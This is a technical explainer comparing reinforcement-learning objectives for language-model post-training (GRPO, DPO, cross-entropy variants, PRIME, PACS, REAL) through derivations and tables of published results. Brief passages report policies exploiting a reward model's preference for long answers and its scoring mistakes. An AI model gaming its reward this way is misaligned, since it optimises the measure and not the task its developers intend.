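Reusing labels matters most when they are slow or expensive to collect. A program can check a mathematical answer quickly, but a doctor can't assess medical advice fast enough to keep up with a training run. The usual solution is to train a reward model on the expert's labels and use it to score new responses, which brings back the extra computation and errors of a separate model. Offline training uses the expert's labels directly, and with the CE loss it doesn't need two responses to the same question.

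Online training has its own problems. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the policy's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated in every regime except offline DPO, and the researchers could not reliably prevent this. They caution that the offline result may be misleading because they measured concentration on the training responses, which the offline policy did not write. In chat, online training exploited the reward model's preference for long answers, so the researchers adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

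Semi-online training lets separate machines generate and grade a large batch of responses in parallel without waiting for each update, though it doesn't reduce the number of responses a developer has to generate. DPO also needs only two responses per prompt in a training step, which takes less memory than GRPO's larger groups. Lanchantin and colleagues expect semi-online training to be useful for agents, whose tasks can take so long that much of strictly online training would be spent waiting for results.

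## How does a GRPO update differ from an update on the log-ratio?

Online DPO and GRPO gave nearly the same accuracy in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, although their formulas look unrelated. The two updates have a lot in common when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

### GRPO's weights for right-or-wrong answers

Suppose a correct response has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and a share p of the group is correct. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages:

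correct response: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

wrong response: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

| Share correct, p | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response | Share × advantage, correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 |

GRPO gives a large upward weight to a rare correct answer on a hard prompt and a large downward weight to a rare wrong answer on an easy one. The upward and downward weights balance on every prompt, and each totals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of correct answers in the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* treats this total as the size of the gradient. It is largest when half the answers are correct.

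The two advantages have sizes in the ratio 1 − p to p. A CE loss with the right offset for each prompt starts with weights in the same ratio, as in the earlier example with 80% good responses, so its first update on a prompt has the same direction as GRPO's. Plain CE starts with equal weights, so the more common label dominates its first update.

Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, rewrite GRPO's objective as a sum over every pair of one correct and one wrong response. For a group with G⁺ correct and G⁻ wrong responses, and leaving aside clipping and response length, the gradient is

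w Σ_i Σ_j [ ∇log π_θ(y_i⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_j⁻|x) ], where w = √(p(1 − p)) / (G⁺G⁻)

With two correct responses in a group of eight, there are 12 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, each with a weight of 0.036. Each correct response is in six of these pairs, so its weights add up to 0.217, which is its advantage of 1.73 divided by the group size.

### A group of two

If a group has one correct and one wrong response, the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO averages over the two responses, so its gradient is half the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities. DPO's first gradient on the same pair is β/2 times that difference. The two updates therefore have the same direction and differ only by a factor of β, which the learning rate can offset. A KL penalty doesn't change the first update, because its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference model.

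GRPO's update can differ in direction from DPO's when the responses have different lengths. The original form of GRPO averages over the tokens of each response. If the correct solution has 200 tokens and the wrong one has 400, each token of the correct solution gets twice the weight, whereas DPO weights all tokens equally. Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, point out that this averaging favours short correct answers and weakens the penalty on long wrong ones. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes another version, used as standard in common software packages, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. With that version, the first update on a pair has exactly the same direction as DPO's.

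### After the first update

Suppose training has widened the gap between the two implicit rewards to 4. DPO's weight on the pair has fallen to 0.018β, about 4% of its starting value. If GRPO samples the same two responses again, their advantages are still +1 and −1, because advantages depend only on which responses are correct.

GRPO's updates on a prompt weaken because the samples change. With groups of two, the share containing one correct and one wrong response falls from 50% to 2% as accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.99. DPO's updates on a fixed pair weaken once the policy separates those two responses, even if it still gives other wrong responses to the prompt.

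Clipping limits how far GRPO can move the policy on one batch, and has an effect only if the developer makes several updates on that batch. This limit is loose compared with the effect of DPO's weight, which shrinks as the difference between the two responses' log-ratios grows. If the probability of every token in two 300-token responses changed by the 20% that ε = 0.2 allows, up in the correct response and down in the wrong one, the difference between the log-ratios would be about 122 nats. At β = 0.05, DPO's weight would then be about 0.5% of its starting value.

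GRPO's ratio resets to 1 with each new batch, whereas DPO's ratio reflects all movement since the start of training. If a solution's log-probability has risen by 44 nats over many batches, DPO's implicit reward for it is 2.2 at β = 0.05, but GRPO's clipped objective treats it like any other new sample. In GRPO, only a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and some runs don't use one.

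Replacing DPO's reference model with the current policy before every update removes this difference. All implicit rewards then return to zero, so the weight is always β/2, and each update on a correct–wrong pair points in the same direction as a two-response GRPO update, apart from the effect of length. Lanchantin and colleagues regularly replaced the reference model in some of their DPO runs, which may partly explain why their DPO results were so close to GRPO's.

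GRPO and DPO can still converge to different policies when labels are uncertain. In the earlier example, two responses were good with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and DPO with β = 1 made the first six times as likely as the second. In a GRPO group of two, a good response gets an advantage of +1 only if the other is bad, so its average advantage is 1 − p, where p is the policy's overall chance of producing a good response. A bad response averages −p. The average update therefore follows the gradient of p, and without a KL penalty it favours the first response until the policy produces only that response. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the first response ends up e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely as the second. GRPO's reward is the probability of being good, which differs by 0.3 between the responses, while DPO fits log-odds, which differ by 1.79.

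### Two responses per prompt against sixteen

Developers usually sample more than two responses per prompt to get a better estimate of the average reward. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) argues that two should be enough, because GRPO works mainly by contrasting correct responses with wrong ones, as DPO does. It also argues that the contrast reduces noise, because two responses by one model to the same prompt have much in common and part of the random variation in their gradients cancels. If the two gradients have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, their difference has 40% of the variance of either one, but if the correlation is below 0.5, the difference has more variance than either.

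Their experiments trained three models for ten passes through about 7,500 math problems from either MATH or the DAPO-Math collection. The table gives accuracy averaged over five test sets, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Starting model | Training problems | Before (%) | 2 responses (%) | 16 responses (%) | Hours, 2 responses | Hours, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
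| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that training with two responses per prompt keeps 98.1% of the performance of training with sixteen, while using 12.5% of the generated responses and 21% of the training time. The accuracies in the table give 97.4%. Both figures include the accuracy the models had before training. Two responses still keep about 94% of the improvement over the starting model overall, and 85% for the DeepSeek model.

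The two-response and sixteen-response runs differed in more than group size. Every batch had 512 responses, so the two-response runs used 256 prompts per batch instead of 32 and made an eighth as many updates. Their learning rate was eight times as high, and they generated 150,000 responses in total, compared with 1.2 million for the sixteen-response runs. The table doesn't show how well the sixteen-response runs would have done if they had stopped at 150,000.

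A separate comparison by Li and colleagues is less favourable to groups of two. They trained Qwen3-4B with groups of two and eight responses. Its average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 64.5% to 65.0% with groups of two and to 66.2% with groups of eight. Groups of two therefore reached 98% of the final score achieved with groups of eight, but only about a third of the improvement. With Phi-4-mini, they achieved about two thirds of the improvement.

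Small groups are weakest on hard prompts. If the policy is right 10% of the time, a group of two contains both a correct and a wrong response 18% of the time, and a group of sixteen does so 81% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends two responses for prompts with a pass rate of 30–70% and larger groups for prompts with a pass rate below 10%. Wu and colleagues argue that eight groups of two are at least as likely to include a correct answer as one group of sixteen, if the policy doesn't get worse between groups. That is true when the total number of responses is the same, but their runs with groups of two generated far fewer responses than their runs with groups of sixteen. A lone correct answer also has a larger advantage in a group of sixteen (3.87) than in a group of two (1).

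Any fixed group size wastes some computation. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question that the policy first solves on its tenth attempt. With a group size of eight, all eight attempts fail and the policy learns nothing from the question, while an easier question gets more attempts than necessary.

The best group size also seems to depend on how much data and compute are available. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 responses with 7-billion-parameter models. Models trained with the largest groups learned most from a given number of distinct training samples, but small groups worked better when compute was scarce. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that training fluctuated more with groups of two responses than with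 larger groups.

### A proof that the objectives differ

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent, despite the subtitle of *It Takes Two*, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". They differ because GRPO's margin between two responses depends on what else the policy sampled, while DPO's does not. The proof uses four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In a group containing only the first two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a margin of 2.0. In a group of all four, the first two have advantages of about 1.28 and 0.39, a margin of about 0.89 (0.91 without rounding).

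GRPO makes the response with a reward of 0.6 less likely in the group of two and more likely in the group of four. This reversal is not specific to GRPO. DPO on all six pairs from the group of four would also make that response more likely at first, because it beats two others and loses to one. The margin changes because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the margin would be 0.4 in both groups.

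Gaikwad's comparison is a little uneven, because DPO's margin is a difference between rewards that the policy has learned, while GRPO's is a difference between advantages computed from outside rewards. But GRPO's margin does depend on the group, even with right-or-wrong rewards. If a fraction p of the group's responses are correct, the margin between a correct and a wrong response is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2.0 when half are correct and 3.3 when one in ten is.

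Both papers are right because they compare different things. Wu and colleagues look at the form of the gradient. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states their point as a theorem. With right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO and DPO both add up differences between the gradients of correct and wrong responses, and they differ only in the positive weights on those differences. Gaikwad looks at the weights and shows that GRPO's depend on the rest of the group, so no fixed loss on pairs can reproduce them.

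Sharing the same differences is a weak form of equivalence. DPO and the least-squares ratio estimator described earlier also share them, yet the estimator gives far more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. When different prompts pull the policy in conflicting directions, the weights determine which way it moves. A proof of non-equivalence also doesn't imply that the trained policies will perform differently. Gaikwad studies objectives, not training runs, and warns that even equivalent objectives can behave differently in training.

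### Adding a DPO term to GRPO

Yari and Koto add a DPO loss to GRPO. They apply it to every pair of responses in a group whose rewards differ by more than a set amount, using length-normalised log-ratios and a fixed reference model. They argue that GRPO alone loses information because it reduces the many comparisons within a group to one number per response.

In pairwise form, a response's reward minus the group mean is the average gap between its reward and each reward in the group, so GRPO already uses all the comparisons. The added term contributes a weight that is largest on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly, and a ratio that measures how much the policy has changed since the start of training.

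Three models were trained on GSM8K with groups of eight answers per problem, then tested on GSM8K and six other math datasets. The table shows the change in single-attempt accuracy relative to ordinary GRPO, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | Average of the six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | +0.2 | +2.0 |

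The gains on unfamiliar problems are consistent but modest and have no error bars. The best β for the added term varied with the model and the test. The rewards also depended on format and the accuracy of the model's stated confidence, so some pairs may have contained two correct answers. The results therefore don't isolate the benefit of contrasting right answers with wrong ones.

Li and colleagues use the pairwise form to motivate a different change. When the policy is trained on a correct solution, its prompt also includes wrong solutions from the same group, and when it is trained on a wrong solution, the prompt includes correct ones. At test time the policy sees only the problem. With groups of eight, this raised GRPO's average accuracy on the four tests by 0.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.3 points for Phi-4-mini. Across seven GRPO set-ups, two models and four tests, accuracy rose by 0.3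 to 1.9 points in 54 of 56 comparisons and fell by 0.1 points in the other two. The gains come from the extra context, since rewriting the objective as a sum over pairs does not change the update.

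## What happens when the cross-entropy loss is trained on fresh samples?

Online DPO did about as well as GRPO in mathematics, but those experiments did not include the CE loss. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 apply the CE loss, or a similar loss, to responses the policy just generated. PRIME uses the loss to train a separate reward model alongside the policy, while PACS and REAL train the policy itself.

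| | PRIME | PACS | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the loss | A separate reward model | The policy | The policy |
| Reference model | The policy's starting point | A recent copy of the policy, replaced from time to time | The snapshot that generated the latest responses |
| Score of a response | β × log-ratio, with β = 0.05 | β × log-ratio minus the average for the other responses, with β = 1 | Log-ratio per token, divided by 0.5 |
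| Responses per prompt | 4 | 8 | 8 |

### The first update on fresh samples

As noted earlier, the more common label dominates plain CE's first update on a prompt. This matters less when the policy generates its own training responses, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over them:

Σ_y π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

While the policy equals the reference model, the update on a response with label l is β(l − ½)∇log π_θ(y|x). The ½ term averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the expected update is β∇p, where p is the policy's probability of answering correctly. The first cross-entropy update on fresh samples therefore raises accuracy on average, as an ordinary policy-gradient update does, and the missing offset only adds noise.

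The same identity limits what a policy can learn from its failures. Raising the log-probability of every sampled response equally has no effect on average, so lowering the wrong responses has the same average effect as raising the correct ones. On a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time, lowering 99 wrong responses has the same average effect as raising one correct response. If the policy never solves the prompt, updates that lower all its wrong responses equally average to zero.

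### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, combine the token scores of an implicit reward model with ordinary outcome rewards. The policy, the reward model and the frozen reference model all start as the same fine-tuned language model. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a rule grades them. A mathematics answer gets 1 or 0, and a program gets the fraction of tests it passes.
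2. A filter removes prompts that the policy solves too often or too rarely, which also gives the reward model a more even mix of labels.
3. The reward model scores each token by β times its log-ratio.
4. A CE update on whole responses trains the reward model on the new grades.
5. PPO's clipped objective updates the policy, with no KL penalty.

Leaving out a discount factor, the advantage of token t is

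A_t = Σ_{s≥t} ( r_s − b ) + ( R − R̄ )

where r_s is the score of token s, b is the average token score in the other responses, R is the response's grade and R̄ is the average grade of the others. Using the average of the other responses as a baseline is called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out).

The three steps of the earlier solution had rewards of 1.5, −2.5 and 0.5. If that solution is wrong and two of the other three responses are correct, outcome rewards alone give each of its tokens an advantage of −0.67. With b at zero, PRIME instead gives the first tokens of the three steps advantages of −1.17, −2.67 and −0.17, so the update penalizes the start of the faulty second step most.

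The policy in the main experiments was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on 230,000 solutions. The table gives average accuracy on seven math and coding tests after 240 steps.

| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only (%) | With PRIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The paper reports an average of 36.9% for RLOO with outcome rewards, but the seven scores in that row average 38.1%. Unless one of those scores is a misprint, PRIME's lead is 2.9 points instead of 4.1. The 15.1 points in the abstract are the final model's improvement, after 592 steps, over the fine-tuned starting model.

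Single checkpoints are also noisy. PRIME's average with RLOO was 36.8% after 80 steps, 36.5% after 160 and 41.0% after 240. With GRPO, more than half of the 1.7-point gain comes from solving five of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems instead of three. But two larger runs support a real gain over RLOO, which Cui and colleagues report as 3.7% when they trained for 800 steps and about 4.4% with 16 responses per prompt.

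PRIME reached the same training reward as RLOO in 40% of the steps. Its steps took 680 seconds each instead of 531, so it needed about half the time overall. PRIME was also much faster than VinePPO, which estimates the value of an unfinished solution by sampling completions. Over 96 steps with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME reached 18.8% on MATH-500 in 1.2 hours, while VinePPO took 13.9 hours to reach 18.4%.

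Li and colleagues, who developed PACS, tested the released PRIME model and measured 18.4% on AIME 2024, averaged over 128 attempts at each problem. Cui and colleagues list 26.7% in their main table, which is eight problems out of 30, so luck could explain much of the difference, although the test settings may also have differed. On MATH-500, Li and colleagues measured a higher score than Cui and colleagues, 82.1% compared with 79.2%.

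### Why the reward model has to keep learning

Cui and colleagues compare PRIME's token scores to potential-based reward shaping, a way of adding intermediate rewards that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. That guarantee requires the added rewards to have the same total for every response to a prompt. PRIME's token scores add up to the reward model's score for the whole response, which varies between responses to the same prompt. If correct answers are graded 1 and wrong answers 0, a wrong answer with a score of 1.5 gets a total reward of 1.5, while a correct answer with a score of 0.2 gets 1.2.

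The policy can therefore gain by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. To test how much updating helps, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on 500,000 additional examples from other language models, then ran PRIME both with the reward model frozen and with it updated on each batch. They measured the reward model's accuracy by how often it scored a correct response above a wrong one.

The frozen model's accuracy started high but fell as the policy's responses changed. The updated model's accuracy rose, and the policy trained with it performed better than the one trained with the frozen model. The best policy came from the standard version, whose reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned policy and at first scores every token zero. Cui and colleagues suggest that this reward model does well because all its training responses come from the policy.

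Other changes to the reward model made little difference. Updating it before it scored a batch made the scores more accurate but left the policy's training rewards about the same. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, reward models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. Replacing the CE loss with DPO changed the average after 96 steps from 32.3% to 32.4%. Cui and colleagues chose CE because it uses less memory.

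The PRIME paper acknowledges that the CE loss leaves a constant for each prompt in the rewards, and argues that subtracting the other responses' average cancels it. The constant cancels exactly only when the responses have equal lengths, because PRIME subtracts a per-token average. For example, if a constant of 1 is spread evenly over each response's tokens and a 200-token response is compared with 400-token ones, the advantage of its first token still includes half of the constant.

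The log-ratio worked less well for predicting the expected outcome, as PPO's value model does, than for rewarding tokens. PPO averaged 36.6% with the running sum of log-ratios as its value and 39.4% with PRIME's token rewards. One likely reason is that the running sum starts at zero whether the prompt is easy or hard.

Summing token scores may also magnify their errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, which replaces the sum with the lowest step reward. In the three-step example, every step up to the mistake would get −2.5 and the last step would get nothing. When scores are summed, a policy can raise its return by adding harmless steps with small positive scores. Using the lowest reward would prevent this.

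*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents. It trains the reward model with a DPO-style loss and uses the latest policy snapshot as the reference. PRIME gives fractional grades for code, although the paper describes it as limited to binary outcomes.

None of the PRIME ablations described here adds the reward model's score once at the end of the response instead of token by token, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from locating good and bad steps. Gao and colleagues' experiment is another reason for caution, since token scores from a CE judge lowered GRPO's accuracy with a much smaller model.

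### PACS

PACS trains the policy on its own log-ratio. For G responses with implicit rewards r_i and labels l_i, the scores and the loss are

ψ_i = r_i − (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j

L = −(1/G) Σ_i [ l_i log σ(ψ_i) + (1 − l_i) log(1 − σ(ψ_i)) ]

Suppose a group has one correct and one wrong response, and the correct one's reward is higher by g. Their scores are g and −g. Since 1 − σ(−g) = σ(g), each response contributes −log σ(g), so the average is the DPO loss. When the pair is freshly sampled, this is the same as online DPO.

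For larger groups, let e_i = l_i − σ(ψ_i) be the prediction error on response i and ē the group's average error. Differentiating the loss gives each response a weight proportional to

β · G/(G − 1) · ( e_i − ē )

At the start, all scores are zero, so e_i − ē equals the label minus the share of correct responses. This is GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation. The first PACS update on a mixed group therefore has the same direction as GRPO's, apart from the effect of response length.

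Li and colleagues say that PACS, unlike GRPO, also learns from groups in which every response is wrong. But when the scores in such a group are equal, every error is −½ and every weight is zero. Since a group's scores sum to zero, equal scores also give the lowest loss. If the scores differ later in training, the loss lowers the highest and raises the lowest, even though all the responses are wrong.

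Their argument uses a different gradient, which treats the subtracted average as a constant and so gives each wrong response a downward weight of β/2 at the start. This gradient also includes a sampling term, because changing the policy changes which responses it generates. The table gives the weights of each part in a group of eight, with β = 1 and all scores at zero.

| Part of the gradient | Correct response, two of eight correct | Wrong response, two of eight correct | Each response, all wrong | Each response, all correct |
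|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, average differentiated | +0.86 | −0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Classification, average held constant | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Sampling term | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The sampling term lowers the probability of each response in proportion to its loss. At the start, every response has the same loss, so the term lowers correct answers as much as wrong ones and cannot steer the policy away from mistakes. Automatic differentiation of the printed loss would omit this term because it treats the sampled responses as fixed data. Unless the programmer prevented it, it would also differentiate the average, and PACS would then learn nothing at the start from a group of only wrong answers.

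On hard prompts, where the policy is rarely right, groups with only wrong responses provide little information, even with the average held constant. The identity for fresh samples shows that the benefit of lowering the probability of wrong responses is proportional to how often the policy is right.

PACS also differs from offline CE training in how far the policy moves between changes of reference model. At β = 1, a 3,000-token response reaches a prediction of 0.9 once its log-ratio is 2.2 nats above the average of the others, or 0.0007 nats per token. The classification weights shrink after very small changes to the policy, so learning can continue only if the reference model is replaced. Li and colleagues replace it because the rewards otherwise grow large and make training unstable. They tried values of β from 0.1 to 10 and found that 0.5 to 1 worked best for single attempts at hard problems.

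### Accuracy and diversity with PACS

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table shows pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that were correct, estimated from 128 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 | AMC 23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 89.9 | 81.7 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 16.3 | 53.8 |
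| Qwen3-8B | PPO | 93.8 | 86.3 | 54.6 | 42.4 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 95.2 | 87.8 | 54.6 | 45.3 | 25.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | PACS | 95.1 | 88.7 | 57.6 | 46.4 | 28.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 91.0 | 82.3 | 46.5 | 34.7 | 17.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | PPO | 93.3 | 86.3 | 52.2 | 40.3 | 21.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 93.9 | 87.0 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 24.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | PACS | 94.8 | 90.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 27.2 | 62.6 |

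PACS gained 9.6 points over the untrained 8B model and GRPO gained 8.0, a difference of 1.6 points. With the 4B model, the difference is 3.0 points. On AIME 2024, three points is about one more problem out of 30.

One ablation, which replaces the average of the other responses with the average of the whole group, gives a rough idea of the noise. With eight responses, this multiplies every score by 7/8, which is the same as lowering β from 1 to 0.875. Such a small change in β should hardly affect accuracy, although Li and colleagues attribute the differences they found to a less biased estimate. Pass@1 changed by at most 0.7 points on the five tests, which suggests the lead over GRPO with the 4B model is more than noise.

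Results over many attempts are less consistent. Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. The same small change in β raised it from 74.8% to 79.0% on AIME 2025, where PACS with the 4B model trailed GRPO by 2.5 points. With the 8B model, PACS trailed GRPO on AMC 23, at 97.4% against 99.7%, a gap of about one problem out of 40. It led on BeyondAIME, at 64.0% against 57.6%.

Much of the lead on BeyondAIME depends on class weights, which compensate for unequal numbers of correct and wrong responses. Without them, PACS reached 59.0% at pass@64. On AIME 2024, however, the unweighted version had a higher pass@1, at 58.9%. An earlier abstract by Li and colleagues reported a much larger advantage over GRPO, 14.4 points at pass@256 on AIME 2025.

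PACS kept the policy's token probabilities more spread out than PPO and GRPO did. Its correct solutions to AIME 2025 problems were also more varied. With the 8B model, the average cosine distance between the solutions' embeddings was 0.039, compared with 0.025 for GRPO. The 8B model trained with PACS also did better outside mathematics. It scored 46.0% on the coding test LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.0% for GRPO, and 52.5% on the science test GPQA, compared with 48.6%.

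Li and colleagues offer a proof that the best PACS policy stays diverse because it is the reference model reweighted by exp(s/β), where s is the log-odds that an answer is correct. But if a checker gives each answer a fixed label, these log-odds are plus or minus infinity and the formula has no finite value. The proof also leaves out the normalising term Z(x) and assumes a fixed reference model, whereas PACS replaces the reference during training.

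The fading weights provide a simpler explanation. Among correct responses to a prompt, the loss gives the largest upward weight to those whose probability has risen least since the reference last changed, which tends to even out the gains. GRPO lacks this tendency because it gives all correct responses to a prompt the same advantage.

### REAL

REAL, the method from *Rewards as Labels*, uses the snapshot that generated the current batch, π_old, as the reference model. For a response y_i with T_i tokens, its score and loss are

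s_i = (1/T_i) log( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x) )

L = log( 1 + Σ_correct e^(−s_i/τ) ) + log( 1 + Σ_wrong e^(s_i/τ) )

The temperature τ has the opposite effect to β, and the experiments use τ = 0.5. Each 1 in the loss represents an anchor, a fictitious response with a score of zero. The loss pushes correct responses above the anchor and wrong ones below it. If there is only one correct response, the first part of the loss equals −log σ(s/τ), which is that response's CE loss. If there are several, they share a limited total weight.

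The table gives the total upward weight on correct responses and the total downward weight on wrong ones at the start, for a group of eight responses. The figures for REAL and plain CE are multiples of 1/τ, while those for GRPO are sums of advantages, so only the balance between upward and downward weight is comparable across methods.

| Correct responses | REAL, up / down | Plain CE, up / down | GRPO, up / down |
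|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0.89 | 0 / 4.0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.88 | 0.5 / 3.5 | 2.65 / 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.67 / 0.86 | 1.0 / 3.0 | 3.46 / 3.46 |
| 4 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 4.00 / 4.00 |
| 8 | 0.89 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

REAL stays much closer to balance than plain CE when one label is rare. Unlike GRPO, it also updates the policy on groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Without the anchor, the loss depends only on gaps between correct and wrong responses, so it is zero on those groups. Removing the anchor lowered average accuracy from 52.6% to 51.4%, which suggests that training on those groups improves accuracy modestly at most.

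### REAL's criticism of GRPO

The argument for REAL starts from the gradient of GRPO's clipped objective. When clipping is inactive, a token's weight in this gradient is its advantage times ρ, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the snapshot. If a token in a correct response has become less likely since sampling, ρ is below 1, so the token gets a smaller upward push, although a larger one seems appropriate. If a token in a wrong response has become more likely, ρ is above 1, and clipping does not limit its downward push.

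These effects are real but rare. *Rewards as Labels* measured them during training, with the clipping limit at 0.2:

| Tokens | Range of ρ | Share of tokens (%) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | Below 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Correct responses | 0.8 to 1 | 4.83 | 0.98 |
| Correct responses | 1 to 1.2 | 94.63 | 1.00 |
| Wrong responses | Above 1.2 | 0.34 | 1.36 |

Only 0.22% of the tokens in correct responses are in the worst range, and restoring the missing weight in the first two rows would increase the total weight on correct responses by less than 0.2%. These tokens could still have a disproportionate effect, because the log-probability of an unlikely token often has a large gradient. But ρ corrects for the use of responses from an older snapshot, so removing it makes the update less faithful to the current policy.

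REAL's alternative weights may change very little within a batch. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens, uses a length-normalised ratio like REAL's. In these experiments, GSPO's clipping limits were 0.0003 and 0.0004 away from a ratio of 1. A REAL score of 0.0004 lowers the weight of a lone correct response from 0.5 to 0.4998. REAL doesn't clip, so its scores could be larger, but a score of 0.05 still lowers the weight only to 0.475.

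REAL's gains over GRPO may therefore come mainly from other differences, such as treating each response as a unit or updating on groups whose responses all have the same label. The missing KL penalty is an unlikely cause, because adding one lowered REAL's average accuracy only to about 52%.

### REAL against its baselines

The experiments used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B. The table gives pass@1 averaged over six mathematics tests, with 16 attempts at each problem. DAPO is a GRPO variant with a looser upper clipping limit.

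| Training | 1.5B, DeepScaleR (%) | 1.5B, DAPO-Math (%) | 7B, DeepScaleR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 37.6 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 47.3 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 45.9 | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| GSPO | 51.9 | 51.1 | 61.5 |
| Plain CE | 50.4 | – | – |
| REAL | 52.6 | 52.3 | 63.2 |

REAL beats GRPO by 9.5 points with the smaller model on DeepScaleR, but beats GSPO by only 0.7. The lead over GSPO comes entirely from the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each. On the other four tests, REAL averages 60.7% and GSPO 61.0%. With the 7B model, REAL's lead over GSPO is larger, at 1.7 points, and comes mostly from AIME.

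The plain-CE variant is the most direct test of the cross-entropy loss on fresh samples. It replaces REAL's two sums with an ordinary CE loss on each response, but keeps the same length-normalised score and temperature. It did 4.5 points better than DAPO, but 1.5 points worse than GSPO and 2.2 worse than REAL.

*Rewards as Labels* attributes the lower accuracy relative to REAL partly to competition between responses in a group and partly to the missing anchor. The missing anchor is a doubtful explanation, because the sigmoid already compares each score with zero, as the anchor does. The uneven weights on correct and wrong responses are a more plausible reason. They only add noise to the first update, and that noise would average out over many samples, but a training run has a limited number of them.

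According to the text, training with a temperature of τ = 0.1 became unstable and collapsed early, yet the ablation table lists this setting at 52.3%, above the 51.5% for τ = 1. Perhaps the 52.3% comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

### Baseline tuning and test conditions

GRPO and DAPO were weak baselines in the smaller REAL experiments. With GRPO, the policy's token probabilities became highly concentrated, and with DAPO they became too spread out. Better settings might have prevented either problem. GRPO's average also rose by 4.2 points when the training set changed from DeepScaleR to DAPO-Math, while REAL's hardly changed.

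The same table lists DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview at 48.8%, 5.7 points above the GRPO baseline. Another group trained it with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and problems. They trained for longer and allowed longer responses, so this is not a fair test of GRPO, but it shows that reinforcement learning can improve this model considerably more than the baseline did.

For the 7B model, the researchers trained only the GSPO baseline themselves and took the GRPO and DAPO figures from earlier publications. Some of those figures come from the 2025 paper on DisCO (discriminative constrained optimisation), which also trains a policy to discriminate between right and wrong answers. The comparison does not include DisCO itself.

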